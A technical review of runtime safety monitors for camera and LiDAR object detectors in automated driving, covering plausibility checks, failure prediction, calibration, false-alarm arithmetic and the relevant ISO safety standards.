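Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a small second network that receives only the contents of the box. The check works like this:

1. The software cuts the box out of the camera image and resizes it.
2. A filter removes colour and most effects of lighting, which leaves something like a drawing of the edges.
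3. The network scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. Its last layers turn these ten scores into a class.
4. If this class differs from the detector's label, the monitor raises an alarm.

An engineer can look up the ten scores afterwards and find, for example, that something detected as a pedestrian had no legs. The colour filter lowers accuracy slightly on clean photographs of people, from 89.3% to 87.4%, but raises it greatly in bad conditions. In simulated fog, accuracy was 84.7% with the filter and 34.6% without it.

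Because the crop leaves out the surroundings, this check should work well on detections that depended on something outside the box. A box of empty pavement, for example, has no arms or legs to find. The check could also reject some lookalikes that a heatmap check would accept, such as the bush. But a poster of a person shows all five body parts and would probably pass.

Keser and colleagues first tested the monitor on YOLOv5's detections in everyday photographs from COCO. It flagged only 4% of the person detections and 12% of the car detections that didn't overlap any labelled object of the same class, and most of its alarms were wrong. But when the researchers inspected more than 50 of the unmatched detections it didn't flag, most had missing or inaccurate labels, so the true figures are probably better.

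They then trained the monitor further on correct and false detections by another detector, SqueezeDet, in about 3,700 KITTI images. After this training, the monitor caught 95% of false pedestrians, up from 1%, with a precision of 72%. It caught 56% of false cars, up from 7%, with a precision of 81%.

As with ThirdEye, the precision depends on how common errors are in the test data. At 72% precision, the monitor would reject about 4% of the real pedestrians if 100 of 1,000 detections were false, but about 37% if 500 were. The researchers split KITTI's frames at random, so nearly identical frames from one drive may be in both the training and test data.

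The extra training also makes the monitor less independent, because the better version has learned the typical errors of one detector. The original version needs only the image, the box and the label, so engineers could keep it when they replace the detector.

Partly hidden pedestrians are a problem here too. If a box contains only half a person, a parked car may be hiding the rest, or the box may be in the wrong place. Keser and colleagues found that their monitor could not distinguish the two cases well. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) also points out that this kind of checker cannot find objects the detector missed.

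### Fitting a car to the laser points

A poster has arms and legs but no depth. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, used this kind of difference to check cars. Their detector, MonoRUn, predicts 3D boxes from camera images. The checker adds LiDAR and a second camera network, Mask R-CNN, which outlines the objects in the image. It then computes four "energies", each of which is zero for a perfect fit:

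- how far the bottom of the box is from the ground
- how far the box tilts away from the ground's surface
- how far the laser points lie from the surface of a typical car
- how much the outline of that car differs from the outline by Mask R-CNN

The first is the simplest. If $z$ is the height of the box's centre, $h$ the height of the box and $g$ the height of the ground below it, the energy is

$$E_{\text{height}} = \left(z - \tfrac{h}{2} - g\right)^2$$

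If a car box is 1.5 m tall and its centre is 1.75 m above the road, its bottom is one metre above the road and its energy is 1. If the centre is at 0.85 m, the energy is 0.01. The researchers reject boxes with an energy above 0.5, which for height alone means that the bottom is more than 71 cm above or below the road.

For the boxes that remain, the software adjusts the position and shape of a model car to fit the laser points as closely as possible. It then repeats the fit with much more weight on keeping the wheels on the road. A real car should fit about as well the second time. In one example, MonoRUn had labelled a truck as a car, and the energy was high because the laser points did not fit any car shape.

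This check does not depend on where the detector's evidence came from, so it could catch ghosts whether their heatmaps are normal or abnormal. For example, a picture of a car on a billboard is flat, and a patch of shadow on the road returns no car-shaped points. The check also needs no access to the detector's internals. But the checker counts a detection as false if Mask R-CNN finds no matching object, so it would remove a real car that MonoRUn found and Mask R-CNN missed. Both networks also use the same camera image, so they may fail on the same objects.

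On KITTI, the filter clearly improved MonoRUn's precision, though Vivekanandan and colleagues show this only as curves. The comparison favours the filter because it uses LiDAR data, which MonoRUn does not use when it runs. They set the threshold using artificially shifted boxes, and real ghost detections may be harder to reject. Some real cars failed the check because of motion or noise in the laser points.

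The method covers only cars, up to 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side. Pedestrians would be much harder because they bend and change shape. The method took about 680 ms per object on an ordinary processor, mostly to fit the shape, though a graphics card could reduce this.

### Moving like a car

An object's movement can also be used to check its label without examining what the detector used. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a monitor for attacks that make a detector mislabel a real object, for example by labelling a car as a person. PercepGuard classifies an object using only the position, height and width of its box in successive frames. These numbers help distinguish a person from a car because a person's box is usually tall and narrow, and a car crossing a junction moves faster than someone on foot. PercepGuard raises an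 alarm if its classification differs from the detector's label.

Man and colleagues summarise the results as a 5% false-alarm rate and 99% detection of attackers who know about the monitor and try to fool it too. One figure comes from BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos from the United States, and the other from Carla, a driving simulator.

| Test | False alarms without an attack | Attacks detected |
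|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, attacker unaware of the monitor | 5% | 99.6% to 100% |
| BDD100K, attacker aware of the monitor | 5% | 86% to 99%, depending on the size of the altered area |
| Carla with vehicle speeds, attacker aware of the monitor | 8% | 99% |

In the Carla test, PercepGuard also received the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. These speeds should help, because an object that keeps pace with a car at 50 km/h is not a pedestrian. But the rise from 86% to 99% may be partly due to the change from real videos to a simulator. In separate tests with real vehicles, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

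PercepGuard needed about five frames to classify an object. The researchers equate this with 0.17 seconds for a camera that takes 30 frames a second, but the BDD100K videos they used have five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, five frames would cover only a sixth as much movement, which might not be enough to classify the object.

PercepGuard is likely to help with an ordinary ghost only when the ghost's motion doesn't fit its label. It could catch a poster of a pedestrian on the side of a bus, because the poster moves like a bus. A roadside bush mistaken for a waiting pedestrian would probably pass, because its tall, narrow box moves across the image just as a pedestrian's would. The check doesn't consider where in the image the detector's evidence came from, and it can't find objects the detector missed. It uses only labels and boxes,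 so it depends little on the detector, though the boxes must be accurate.

### Warning of missed objects

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no bounding box to check, but its layers have still processed the scene. Several monitors therefore learn to predict from the detector's internal activations when it is likely to be failing. To build such a monitor, engineers run the detector on labelled recordings, mark each frame as "error" or "no error", and train a second network to predict the mark from the activations.

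In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023) tested a monitor that uses a camera detector's activations to flag frames with errors. On BDD100K, setting the weakest activations to zero first reduced the proportion of error frames that the monitor missed from 24% to 11%. However, 11% was the best result from five settings, and the monitor missed between 23% and 35% with the other four, so the improvement may not be reliable.

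In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found that earlier layers of LiDAR detectors gave better warnings than the last one, which they attribute to the sparseness of laser data. The monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) learns how much weight to give each layer of a camera detector. *TRIM* instead reduces each feature map to five statistics, such as its mean and maximum, and follows them over four frames.

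| Monitor | Sensor | What counts as an error frame | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues (2023) | Camera | Average precision below 0.5 | 0.81 on BDD100K, 0.84 on KITTI |
| Yatbaz and colleagues (2024), middle layer | LiDAR | Any missed object | 0.84 on KITTI, 0.93 on nuScenes |
| Keser and Knoll | Camera | Any missed object | 0.84 and 0.91 on KITTI, 0.72 and 0.80 on BDD100K |
| *TRIM* | LiDAR | Missed road user in a corridor ahead | 0.70 on nuScenes |

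Both monitors used the detector CenterPoint and the nuScenes recordings, so the most likely reason for the difference between 0.93 and 0.70 is that the two tests defined errors differently. In the 2024 test, an object counted as missed if no box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7. A crowded scene nearly always contains at least one such object, so a monitor could do well by recognising crowded scenes. *TRIM* counts only objects up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, and accepts a box whose centre is within 3 m. Its AUROC rose when the researchers made the matching stricter, which fits this explanation.

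The *TRIM* figure is more relevant to a car. To catch 95% of the frames with errors, the monitor had to flag 76% of the frames without errors, and to catch half, it flagged 24%. Using the highest class score in the frame to detect errors was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44, probably because frames with missed objects contain more objects in total and so tend to have a higher maximum score. *TRIM* recommends its monitor as a supplement to other evidence, not as an alarm by itself.

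Monitors that use activations also don't always do much better than those that use only the detector's outputs. On KITTI, Keser and Knoll's monitor scored 0.84 with one detector and 0.91 with the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.85 for a monitor that used only the confidence scores. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, the gains were only about 0.01 and 0.02.

These monitors cover missed objects, the one case in which a heatmap check has nothing to examine. They are also fast enough. The 2024 monitor took about 2 ms per frame on a graphics card when it used the middle layer. But like ThirdEye's, their alarms apply to the whole frame, so they signal that something may be missing but not what or where. In the tests based on missed objects, a frame with a ghost but no missed object would not count as an error.

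These monitors also depend heavily on the detector they check. Engineers need access to its layers and would normally have to retrain the monitor after each update to the detector.

### An error probability for each box

Internal activations can also help check single detections. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) uses them to estimate how likely each box is to be wrong and in what way. A box may have the wrong label, a poor position or both, duplicate another box, or lie on background with no object (a ghost).

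The researchers trained one estimator on the detector's outputs and the position and size of the box, and another on the same information plus the detector's internal features. They repeated this comparison under 16 conditions, which varied the type of image (everyday photographs or driving scenes), the random seed, and the share of the images used to train the detector (10% to 25%). A heatmap check needs the same kind of comparison, with and without the heatmap information.

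The internal features improved the ranking of errors in 15 of the 16 conditions, measured by AUPR corrected for how common each error was. They helped every time for ghosts, duplicates and badly placed boxes, but in only two conditions for wrong labels, perhaps because the class probabilities already contain most of what the network has computed about the label.

However, the estimated probabilities did not become more accurate overall. The internal features improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), in only four conditions. An estimator may therefore correctly rank one box as more doubtful than another while giving both the wrong probability. A car that brakes when the probability that a detected pedestrian is real exceeds 10% needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking.

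Nakaya and colleagues built the estimator to choose new training images, not to run in a car. Their detectors were small and trained on relatively few images, so they probably made more obvious errors than a finished product would. The estimator can catch ghosts wherever the evidence lay, if their internal features differ from those of correct detections, but a perfect lookalike may have much the same features. It gives no estimate for objects the detector missed. Because it uses the detector's features, it needs retraining when the detector changes.

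### Turning the class score into a probability

Calibration can also make the class score itself a better safeguard. A detector is overconfident if, for example, only 60% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration uses labelled data to correct the scores, and researchers measure the remaining mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group detections by score, take the difference between the average score and the proportion correct in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 detections have an average score of 0.8 and 60 are correct, while another 300 have an average score of 0.3 and 75 are correct. The differences are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is (100 × 0.20 + 300 × 0.05) / 400, or 8.75%.

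A correction to confidence scores learned in good weather may be wrong in snow. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the correction for each detection by a transformer detector. It learns which of the detector's internal query vectors are typical of correct detections. If a new detection's vector is unusual, it can reduce the detection's confidence, for example by dividing the raw score by a larger number before converting it into a probability. A raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, but dividing it by 2 first gives 0.73.

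The table shows the calibration error for one type of correction, fitted separately for each class.

| Detector and test data | No correction | Ordinary correction | Adjusted for unusual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, nuScenes | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| LiDAR, nuScenes | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Camera, simulated bad weather and faults | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| LiDAR, simulated bad weather and faults | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
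| Camera, trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary correction. The adjustment made a substantial difference only in the move from Boston to Singapore.

Ordinary calibration also can't tell a ghost from a real pedestrian with the same class score, because it gives both the same new score. It makes scores better reflect how often detections are correct, but doesn't change their ranking within a class. The adjustment for unusual vectors can separate the two, but the researchers did not measure how well. It would probably fail on lookalikes, since a bush that produces a typical pedestrian vector would keep its high score. The adjustment also can't help with missed objects.

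The method needs access to the query vectors and must be refitted after the detector is retrained, so it is no more independent of the detector than an attention heatmap is. A simple version took only 0.58 ms for 300 queries, with nearly the same calibration error as the slower version in the table. CMT, the detector behind the Aachen heatmaps, also uses object queries, so researchers could test on the same detections whether the share of attention inside the box adds information beyond how unusual the query vector is.

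### Deliberate attacks

A heatmap may help against attacks that place a misleading pattern next to an object. If the pattern causes the detection, much of the heat may lie on the pattern, outside the bounding box. Radar images provide some indirect evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) used heatmaps to show people where an attacker had added false reflections. The 50 hottest pixels covered between 55% and 91% of the added reflections, depending on the network and the type of attack.

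If the pattern is on the object itself, as in the PercepGuard tests, the heat can fall inside the box, and the share of heat there can look normal. Comparing the heatmap with a reference map might still reveal an unusual arrangement of heat.

Attackers can also target the heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, reports that very small changes to an image can greatly alter gradient heatmaps, including those from Grad-CAM, while the network's output stays almost the same. An attacker who knows about the check could therefore try to produce a false detection with a normal heatmap. PercepGuard lost up to 14 percentage points on BDD100K when the attacker accounted for the monitor, and a heatmap check needs a similar test before anyone relies on it for security. Checks based on LiDAR or vehicle speed have an advantage because changing the camera image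 does not change those measurements.

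## From a score to an alarm in a moving car

AUROC measures how well a score ranks detections that researchers have already collected and labelled. A monitor in a moving car has to decide whether to raise an alarm for each new detection, using a threshold that engineers set beforehand. Nearly all of those detections will be correct. The monitor also has to finish before the next frame arrives, and the car needs a safe way to respond to an alarm.

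### Why most alarms would be false

In this invented example, a detector reports 20 objects per frame at 10 frames a second, so the monitor checks 720,000 detections an hour. One in 1,000 of those detections is a ghost. The monitor catches 90% of the ghosts and raises false alarms on 1% of the correct detections.

An hour of driving then contains 720 ghosts and 719,280 correct detections. The monitor raises 648 true alarms and about 7,200 false ones (about two per second), so only about 8% of its alarms are right.

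If $p$ is the proportion of ghosts, $r$ the proportion of ghosts that the monitor catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies this formula to other cases, with $r$ always at 90%.

| Errors among the detections | False-alarm rate | True alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
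| 77 in 100 | 1% | 498,960 | 1,656 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 648 | 7,193 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 648 | 719 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 65 | 7,199 | 0.9% |

The first row uses the proportion of false positives in Gu and colleagues' KITTI data. In the car, more than nine in ten alarms from a monitor that looks almost perfect on such data would be false. Catching more ghosts would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 720, only 9% of its alarms would be right. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help much more.

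The invented monitor is also better than any heatmap score tested so far. If the scores of false and correct detections followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.995, compared with 0.908 for the best heatmap score on KITTI. Under the same assumption, a threshold on that heatmap score that caught 90% of false detections would also raise alarms on more than a quarter of correct ones. That would be nearly 200,000 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 300 would be right. PercepGuard had a lower false-alarm rate, 5%, on real driving videos. Even at that rate, if it applied to every detection, fewer than 2% of alarms would be right.

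### Waiting for several frames

A simple remedy is to act only when the monitor flags the same object in three frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01³, or one in a million, which would mean less than one false alarm an hour. The monitor would still catch 0.9³, or 73%, of the ghosts that last three frames.

However, a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car looks much the same a tenth of a second later, and so does the heatmap. If the first heatmap triggers a false alarm, the next two probably will too. The table assumes that some false alarms come from objects that the monitor flags in every frame and the rest occur at random. In each row, the monitor also raises about 525 true alarms an hour.

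| Proportion of false alarms that persist | False alarms per hour after three frames | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| One tenth | 720 | 42% |
| Half | 3,600 | 13% |
| All | 7,200 | 7% |

In the last row, waiting is slightly worse than acting at once, because it misses some ghosts without removing any false alarms. Gu and colleagues scored each detection separately, so we can't tell which row is closest to reality. Researchers could find out by following each object through a recorded drive and counting how many consecutive frames the monitor flags it.

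Ghosts that the check misses can persist too. The car's tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, may already discard a ghost that appears only once. The remaining ghosts are more likely to come from things like the roadside bush, whose heatmap could look normal in every frame.

The same problem affects safety targets for the detector itself. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through requirements for a stop-sign detector. The detector should find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames and, as the wording is presumably meant, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1%. At 10 frames a second, the 1% target allows 360 false frames an hour. If they occurred at random, three in a row would happen about once every 28 hours.

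But suppose an advertising board causes a false detection in every frame as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 80 m in about 58 frames. Six such boards in an hour would produce 348 false frames, so the detector would meet the 1% target even though the car might stop for all six. A target for the number of separate false objects per hour would reveal this problem, and a monitor needs the same kind of target for its false alarms.

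Waiting also takes time. Two extra frames add 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 6 metres.

### Computing the heatmap before the next frame

At 10 frames a second, the detector and the monitor together have 100 ms per frame. The Aachen research vehicle's detector uses about 24 ms of this. The table compares the extra work for a frame with 20 detections.

| Heatmap | Extra work | Time |
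|---|---|---|
| Attention weights on their original grid | Averaging weights the detector has already computed | Probably a few milliseconds at most |
| ODAM | 20 partial backward passes | About 40 ms |
| Plain gradients | 20 full gradient computations | About 1 second, if each takes 50 ms |
| Attention maps by Xiang and colleagues | 20 maps for large street images | About 7 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 400 gradient computations | About 20 seconds, if each takes 50 ms |
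| *OccAM's Laser* | 3,000 runs with masked laser points | About 50 seconds |
| D-RISE | 5,000 runs with masked images | 70 to 170 seconds |

The times for ODAM and for Xiang and colleagues' maps are measured times for a single detection, multiplied by 20. The times for *OccAM's Laser* and D-RISE were measured for whole scenes or images. The other times are estimates. A graphics card can process several gradients in parallel, which would reduce the times for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The masking methods would need to be at least 500 times faster to fit into 100 ms.

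The computation needed to average attention weights can be estimated by counting them. For each detection, CMT has 48 weights for each of its 56,400 tokens, so 20 detections require averaging about 54 million numbers, which is a small job for a graphics card. But some fast implementations of attention never store the weights, so engineers would have to recompute them or use a slower implementation.

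ODAM can finish within the time available for an average frame, but not necessarily for a busy one. At a crossing with 60 detections, it would need 120 ms for the heatmaps alone. The monitor would fall behind in the scenes where the most people are at risk, so engineers should report the slowest cases as well as the average.

In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman found that only a few of the monitoring studies they reviewed mentioned how much computing their methods needed, and that the field had no agreed limit for it.

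Checking only objects that could make the car brake or swerve would save time. If one detection in 20 were such an object, ODAM would need about 2 ms per frame, and the hypothetical monitor would raise 360 false alarms an hour instead of 7,200. However, the share of alarms that are correct would stay at 8% unless ghosts were more common among those objects.

Engineers could also use a heatmap that is quick to compute to decide when to run a slower test. If the attention map triggers an alarm, the monitor could black out the contents of the box and run the detector again. With 20 detections per frame and alarms on about 1% of them, this would add one run every five frames on average. The car would still need spare computing power for frames with several alarms.

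### Responding to a flag

Many flags need no immediate response. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) distinguish an error by the network from a failure of the vehicle, such as unnecessary braking. Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there behind a fence is an error, but it may never affect how the car drives.

The simplest response to an alarm about an object in the car's path is to delete the detection. In the example, this would remove 648 ghosts an hour, but also about 7,200 correct detections, including some of pedestrians in front of the car.

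These mistakes aren't equally serious. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes risk as how often something happens multiplied by how severe it is. If the car deletes the detection of a real pedestrian, it may hit that person at full speed. If it keeps a ghost, it usually brakes needlessly. Needless braking can also cause harm, and Hawkins mentions rear-end collisions and sudden overtaking by other drivers. But the driver behind may still be able to react, while a pedestrian has little protection from a car that doesn't brake.

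If $q$ is the probability that a flagged detection is a ghost, deleting it is better only if

$$q \times \text{cost of keeping a ghost} \;>\; (1-q) \times \text{cost of deleting a real object}$$

When $q$ is 8%, deleting the detection makes sense only if keeping a ghost is at least about 11 times as harmful as deleting a real pedestrian. If deleting the pedestrian is instead 1,000 times as harmful as keeping a ghost, the car should delete the detection only when $q$ is above 99.9%. No heatmap check has been shown to come close to that certainty.

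A safer response is for the driving software to keep the detection but treat it as less certain. In the example, the odds that a detection is real are 999 to 1 before the check. A flag is 90 times as likely for a ghost as for a correct detection (90% against 1%), so a flag lowers the odds to about 11 to 1. The detection still has a 92% chance of being real, so the car should still brake for a pedestrian.

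A second flag, if it were independent of the first, would lower the chance that the object is a pedestrian from 92% to 11%. A car that brakes whenever that chance exceeds 10% would still brake. If the second flag comes from a nearly identical frame, it adds little information and the chance stays close to 92%.

The car can also consult another sensor. Abrecht and colleagues list sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a way to reduce the effect of a single network's errors. Hawkins suggests using the car's GPS position to estimate whether a stop sign is likely at that location. If another sensor confirms a flagged detection, that is a good reason to keep it. But Cao and colleagues found that many real pedestrians show up in only one sensor's data, so lack of confirmation is a weaker reason to delete a detection.

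Sämann and colleagues suggest slowing down in response to unfamiliar input, which gives the sensors more time. Slowing down is a less obvious choice for a suspected ghost, because the monitor is supposed to prevent needless braking. Still, slowing gently while the car waits for the next few frames may be better than braking hard at once or ignoring the object.

Yatbaz and colleagues describe stronger responses that depend on the level of automation. At Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, an alarm can hand control to that person. At Level 4, where the car must manage without a person, the alarm can trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. Neither response would be practical with two false alarms a second. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% could adjust weights or request further checks, but it should not be able to stop the car.

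### What the safety standards require

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to such a monitor, and neither requires a heatmap. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but mistakes a bush for a pedestrian. The ISO 26262 series covers broken hardware and faulty software.

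ISO gives an example that closely resembles a ghost detection. On a highway, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's limited ability to recognise objects is a "functional insufficiency". Abrecht and colleagues apply the same sequence to neural networks, where the triggering condition exposes the weakness, the network produces a wrong output, and that output may lead to dangerous driving. The purpose of a heatmap monitor would be to keep the wrong output from affecting the driving.

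ISO calls a component's weakness a single-point insufficiency if it can cause dangerous driving by itself, and a multiple-point insufficiency if another component must fail too. Engineers who add a monitor can argue that the car brakes for an object that isn't there only if both the detector and the monitor fail. But the safety argument also has to cover the new hazard that the monitor can introduce, because a false alarm may make the car discard a correct detection of a pedestrian.

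ISO 21448 also calls for an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and evidence that the vehicle meets it. An AUROC cannot provide that evidence. Engineers can get it by test driving, but a low limit takes a very long time to verify. If a car drives $n$ hours without an incident, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. To show by driving alone that the monitor causes fewer than one dangerous deletion per million hours, they would need to drive about three million hours without one.

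Cybersecurity threats are outside the scope of ISO 21448. A heatmap check meant to catch deliberate attacks would therefore need a separate security argument.

The other document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts these ideas to AI. It covers AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it would apply to an autoencoder that checks heatmaps if the car's safety depended on it. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements, so it asks for an assurance argument specific to each project. For a heatmap monitor, engineers would have to explain which errors it should catch, how often it may fail, and why their tests support those numbers.

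*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which they have not done for Level 3 systems. Hawkins shows how they might do this for a simpler task. The method starts with the number of missed stop signs permitted per 1,000 miles, then works out how often the detector may miss a single sign and how many frames it needs to recognise one.

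Hawkins then combines the targets for missed signs, false signs and position into one requirement, a score of at least 0.90 on a common benchmark measure called mean average precision. Hawkins notes that engineers must show that meeting this requirement also meets each of the original targets. Otherwise, a good result on missed signs could make up for too many false ones.

Both documents also cover the period after a car goes on sale, when a heatmap monitor might be useful even with many false alarms. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. In the example, an engineer who reviewed 100 flagged detections would find about eight ghosts, while 1,000 detections chosen at random would contain only one. The car would not have to act on the flags. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar use for a different monitor,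 whose logged alarms help engineers improve the network or its safety rules.

Earlier proposals also put heatmaps outside the moving car. Sämann and colleagues listed them under offline testing, where an expert inspects them, and reserved monitoring in the car for measures of uncertainty and unfamiliar input. In an August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO placed "attention or saliency maps" among safety measures for training, separate from monitoring. Engineers could still use a heatmap monitor, but they would have little established practice to cite. ISO has since marked ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

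### When the detector and the monitor fail together

The argument that a ghost gets through only if both the detector and the monitor fail is strong only if they fail for different reasons. If 1 detection in 1,000 is a ghost and the monitor misses 10% of ghosts, multiplying these rates by the number of detections per hour gives 72 missed ghosts an hour. This calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well whenever the detector makes mistakes.

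Suppose instead that low sun affects both components for a tenth of the driving time.

| Conditions | Share of driving time | Ghosts per 1,000 detections | Ghosts the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 90% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Low sun | 10% | 5.5 | 55% |
| Average over driving time | | 1.0 | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, but now the monitor misses 234 ghosts an hour instead of 72. In low sun, it misses about 2,200 an hour. Engineers who multiplied the averages would underestimate the overall risk by more than a factor of three, and the risk in low sun by a factor of 30.

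A heatmap monitor is especially prone to this problem because its heatmap comes from the detector it checks, so one triggering condition, such as the roadside bush, can make both fail. A check that fits the box to laser points may also fail, but it is less likely to fail on the same camera image for the same reason. Engineers should therefore measure how often the monitor misses the detector's actual ghosts, separately for conditions such as rain, darkness and low sun.

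Schotschneider and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that no single runtime monitor can cover all safety risks. Monitors that examine the input can find obvious anomalies but are worse at finding subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitors of the network's internal activations can reveal more about the causes of an error, but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple, but networks can be highly confident and wrong in unfamiliar situations. Only two of the 16 monitors in the survey use heatmaps or similar attributions. One of the 16 is designed to find missed objects, and none is listed as targeting ghost detections separately.

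Schotschneider and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of monitor. In the example, suppose the car acts only when a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If the two monitors were independent, both would flag 583 ghosts and 72 correct detections an hour, so 89% of the joint alarms would be for ghosts. If the second monitor used another heatmap from the same detector, it would probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms, and that share could be much closer to the original 8%.
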